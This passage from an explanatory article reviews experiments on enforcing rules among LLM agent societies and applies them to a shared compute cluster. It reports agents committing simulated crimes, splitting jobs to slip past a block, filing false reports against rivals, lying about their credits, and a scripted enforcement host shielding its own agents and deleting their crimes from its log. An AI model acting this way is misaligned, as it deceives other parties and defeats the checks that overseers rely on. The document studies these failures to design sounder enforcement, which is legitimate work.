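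| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 92.9% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
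| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper concludes that they cooperate less than the others, and on average they did contribute less. Their choice of group varied much more. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions, while GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, chose it only 59 per cent of the time. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. However, the high-effort figure and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

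An agent may also join a group that can punish without being willing to punish. GPT-4o chose that group almost every time and then punished nobody. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Some agents may have joined for the rewards that the same group offered. The human percentage also covers only the final rounds, while the models' percentages are averages over the whole game.

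The researchers ran these models between January and March 2025, and nobody seems to have used newer models to directly replicate the choice between groups. The study is therefore good evidence that models differed widely at the time, but we can't infer much from it about what a current agent would choose.

### Punishment that makes things worse

Newer experiments let agents punish one another but not choose between groups. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a public goods game on open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. When players could pay to punish one another, contributions in the last round fell in four of the nine models with usable results, in one case by about half of the amount each player had available to contribute. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most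 on punishment. In the human experiment used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions.

However, punishment had less to correct among the models. People tend to give less and less when nobody can punish them, but of the 11 models with complete results, seven gave more at the end of the ordinary game than at the start, and only one gave less. Several were already giving nearly everything, so their contributions could hardly rise.

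Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several kinds of enforcement in one market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The market ran for 200 rounds, and from round 51 the researchers added programs that always cheated, until there were 16 of them. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings under six of the eight arrangements:

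| Arrangement | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Optional mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator with rising fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to a court, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 189 | 685 |

The mediator is a form of regimentation that the agents helped to design by proposing versions of it and voting on them at the start. In each trade, both sides could then agree to have the mediator deliver the goods on the agreed terms, so neither could cheat. About 58 per cent of trades went through it. The agents could not vote to have no mediator, but their regular use of it suggests that they valued the protection, which was free to use.

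Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for punishment to agents leaving the punishing to others. This explanation doesn't fit the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived. If few agents had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only, yet it earned 41 per cent less. The agents were more likely punishing one another, since each unit spent on punishment destroyed three more. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once.

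Penalties can work well when they are automatic. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. Without any added mechanism, the models consistently let each other down. Mediators and contracts were the most effective remedies. Under a contract, the players agree that certain actions trigger payments between them.

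The prisoner's dilemma shows why such a payment works. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. Suppose a player who defects alone must pay the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 1.5, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 has the same effect. Because the payment is automatic, no one has to detect violations or recruit a punisher.

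Enforcement that takes too many steps can do more harm than the cheating it prevents. Contracts did worse in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to propose, review and sign each one. The number of trades fell from about 12,600 with messages only to 2,700 with contracts.

### Blocking and punishing crime in a simulated town

The most detailed comparison of regimentation and sanctions comes from Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who work on CoordX, a protocol for keeping shared records. They rebuilt the town of Emergence World from its published prompts and logs. In the original towns, reporting a crime had no effect. The rebuilt town had ten Grok agents and 39 tools, including four for committing crimes (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). The researchers completed 79 runs across four studies, each run lasting two or three simulated days. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before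 the main runs of each study.

The first three studies compared these conditions:

| Average crimes per run | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.3 | 38.2 | – |
| Signed record of every action, no enforcement | 8.7 | – | – |
| Penalties, with proof from witnesses | – | 53.4 | 30.8 |
| Penalties, with proof from the signed record | – | 52.0 | 23.6 |
| Crimes blocked in advance | 0 | 0 | – |

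Figures from different studies are not comparable, because the researchers changed the rewards for crime after Study 1 and shortened the runs in Study 3.

The software was designed to block acts such as punching, so the zeros in the last row show that it worked, not that the agents behaved better. The software blocked 124 attempts in eight runs. Blocking crime also did not guarantee that the town survived. In one run of Study 1, seven of the ten agents ran out of energy and died.

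A partial block can lead agents to cause harm in another way. In some runs, agents could commit each type of crime up to a fixed number of times, and in one of these runs they turned to punching once they had used up their allowance of intimidation. In the cluster, a block on oversized jobs could lead an agent to split one job into ten small ones, so the scheduler has to count a firm's total use.

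Signing every action made no clear difference to the number of crimes when the record went unused. Runs with signatures averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 without them, but individual runs without signatures ranged from 0 to 33. A record helps only if a program uses it to refuse actions or someone uses it to prove a complaint.

### Why the penalties failed

Study 2 barely tested penalties, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did. In Study 3 they could report from anywhere, and they made about one report for every three crimes. The signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent when proof depended on witnesses. Agents also committed fewer crimes with the record, 118 compared with 154.

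Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute that drop to the agents who were rarely punished, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But their counts imply that the main offender's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, and that this decrease of 19 was slightly more than half of the total drop. The instructions also differed. Agents in one condition read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read only that it might be, so the statement may have had its own effect.

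The penalties did not stop the agents who received them from committing more crimes. After 49 of 57 penalties, the same agent committed another crime, and seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run. The median time between a penalty and the agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Anchor's profile included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than something to avoid. The penalties failed to stop Anchor, but the study does not show how agents in general respond to penalties, because it used a single model, Grok, and Anchor had been instructed to cause trouble.

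The penalties were also too small to deter even an agent that cared only about influence. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points when the proof came from the record and 34 when it came from witnesses. Anchor received a penalty for 23 per cent of its crimes, so it lost an average of about 49 points per crime. At that rate, the penalty would have had to exceed about 345 points to make intimidation unprofitable.

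Other experiments suggest that agents with a profit goal do respond to penalties. In *Institutional AI*, monitoring and fines did far more than a written ban to stop agents from dividing a market. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite tests from *Law in Silico* in which agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. Penalties seem to work when they take away something the agents are pursuing. Firm A's agents aim to finish jobs, so losing units should matter to them, but the firms can't be sure without seeing A's instructions.

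Charging the firm is therefore safer than charging the agent. A firm that loses units has a reason to rewrite its agent's instructions, and neither the agent nor the other firms can rewrite them.

### Who runs the enforcement

In the first three studies, a single honest program checked every action and judged every report. In Study 4, the experiment with three organisations, one organisation hosted the enforcement. The host prevented all crime while it was honest, but when it cheated, it shielded its own agents and punished innocent ones. The researchers scripted the cheating, so the study doesn't measure how likely a host is to cheat.

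Written rules did not prevent the crimes. In every version of Study 4, the agents' instructions said that the system refused crimes and used the record to prove reports. But the host skipped the check for its own agents and deleted their crimes from its log. Even members of the host's own organisation were victims, in 39 of the 71 crimes.

The agents did little to protect themselves. Members of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They didn't retaliate, and no agent proposed removing a member of the host's organisation, though the rules allowed it. People who rely on agents to notice that their own enforcement has failed may not find out for a long time.

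The alternative was a record that every organisation checked for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own approved it, and a complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's own confirmed it. The cheating organisation therefore could not approve its own agents' crimes or convict anyone by itself. This result also follows from the design of the protocol, which two of the researchers created.

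The same rules leave some gaps that the study did not test. Two organisations working together could convict an innocent agent of the third. Any one organisation could block the others' legitimate actions by refusing to approve them. The program that carried out approved actions in the town was honest throughout, so the study also did not test what would happen if it were not.

That last assumption matters most for the cluster. If A owns the machines, it can start a job that B and C never approved, whatever the shared record contains. Their copies of the record would help them prove a violation if they noticed it, but could not prevent one. Regimentation therefore depends on who controls the equipment. B and C need either an outside company to run it or a contract that makes A pay for unauthorised jobs.

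### Rules that a program cannot check

A program can check whether an agent called a certain tool, how often, and with what permission, but it cannot reliably decide what a message means to the agent that reads it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept that their agents could still insult, mislead or conspire against one another through permitted messages, and they cite theoretical work arguing that no filter for meaning can be complete. A ban on misleading speech is the clearest example, because a claim that a job is urgent may be true, false or a matter of opinion, and the same words may mislead one reader and inform another.

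Such a rule needs someone to report violations and someone to judge them, and both roles are open to abuse. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings, including a social network where agents advertised products and had to avoid deceptive claims. Half the agents were badly behaved. Some were told to win at all costs, and others ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising or reporting.

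At first, any report removed the accused agent. Many of the badly behaved agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. When those agents ran on the specially trained models, the advertising network and a market for chatbots lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

Having a small language model check each report improved the results in every setting. Removing anyone whose report failed the check deterred abuse, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. The most consistent system instead gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

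reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets how heavily failures count. Each failure counts more than the one before. With *k* = 3, an agent with four confirmed reports and no failures has a reputation of 6/7, or 0.86. If it has also made four false reports, its reputation is 6/37, or 0.16. Counting each failure only once would give 6/11, or 0.55, so an agent could offset its false reports by mixing in true ones.

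The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least two thirds. A newcomer starts with a reputation of two thirds, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but it would take five reports from agents with a reputation of 0.16. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

The study relies on language models to decide what counts as a violation. When Ye and Steinhardt compared their main judge with a more expensive one, the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. That much disagreement is a reason to keep penalties for misleading speech mild and to let people review serious cases. With only three firms, a reporter's reputation would also be based on very few reports.

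Firms can sometimes replace part of a rule about meaning with one that a program can check. Some agents in Emergence World falsely claimed to have no credits when they asked for some. Attaching the sender's real balance to every request would have made that lie useless. In the cluster, the rule could let an agent call a job urgent only if its firm had registered a deadline before the job entered the queue. Agents could still mislead one another in other ways, but the firms would have fewer disputes to judge.

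### Voting on the enforcement with the rule

If nothing enforces a rule, a vote for it is a statement of intent. Adopting the rule may still have some value, because agents often follow instructions they have read. But an agent gives up nothing by supporting a strict rule it can later ignore, so even a unanimous vote is little evidence of what the agents will do. If one party runs the enforcement, it can override the vote's result without winning another vote or changing the rule's text.

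Each proposal in the cluster should therefore specify how it will work in practice. For a rule that a program will enforce, that means naming the program and who can change it. For one that relies on penalties, it means stating who detects violations, who judges them and who pays. The firms might enforce their main rules as follows:

| Rule | Enforcement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm stays within its daily share | The scheduler refuses the job, with a paid exception for emergencies | A program can count units, and some overruns are justified |
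| Nobody alters the usage records | No agent has permission to edit them, and each firm keeps a copy | No gain should excuse a violation |
| Firms return borrowed units on time | Automatic deduction from the borrower's next share | The penalty is certain and compensates the lender |
| Agents do not exaggerate a job's urgency | Registered deadlines, then complaints to an outside judge | A program can check only part of the rule |

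The firms should treat the scheduler's code and settings as reserved rules, because an agent that could edit them could change the rules without winning a vote. Before a new rule takes effect, each firm should also have a test agent try to break it. If the scheduler stops B's and C's test agents but not A's, the firms will learn this before anyone relies on the rule.
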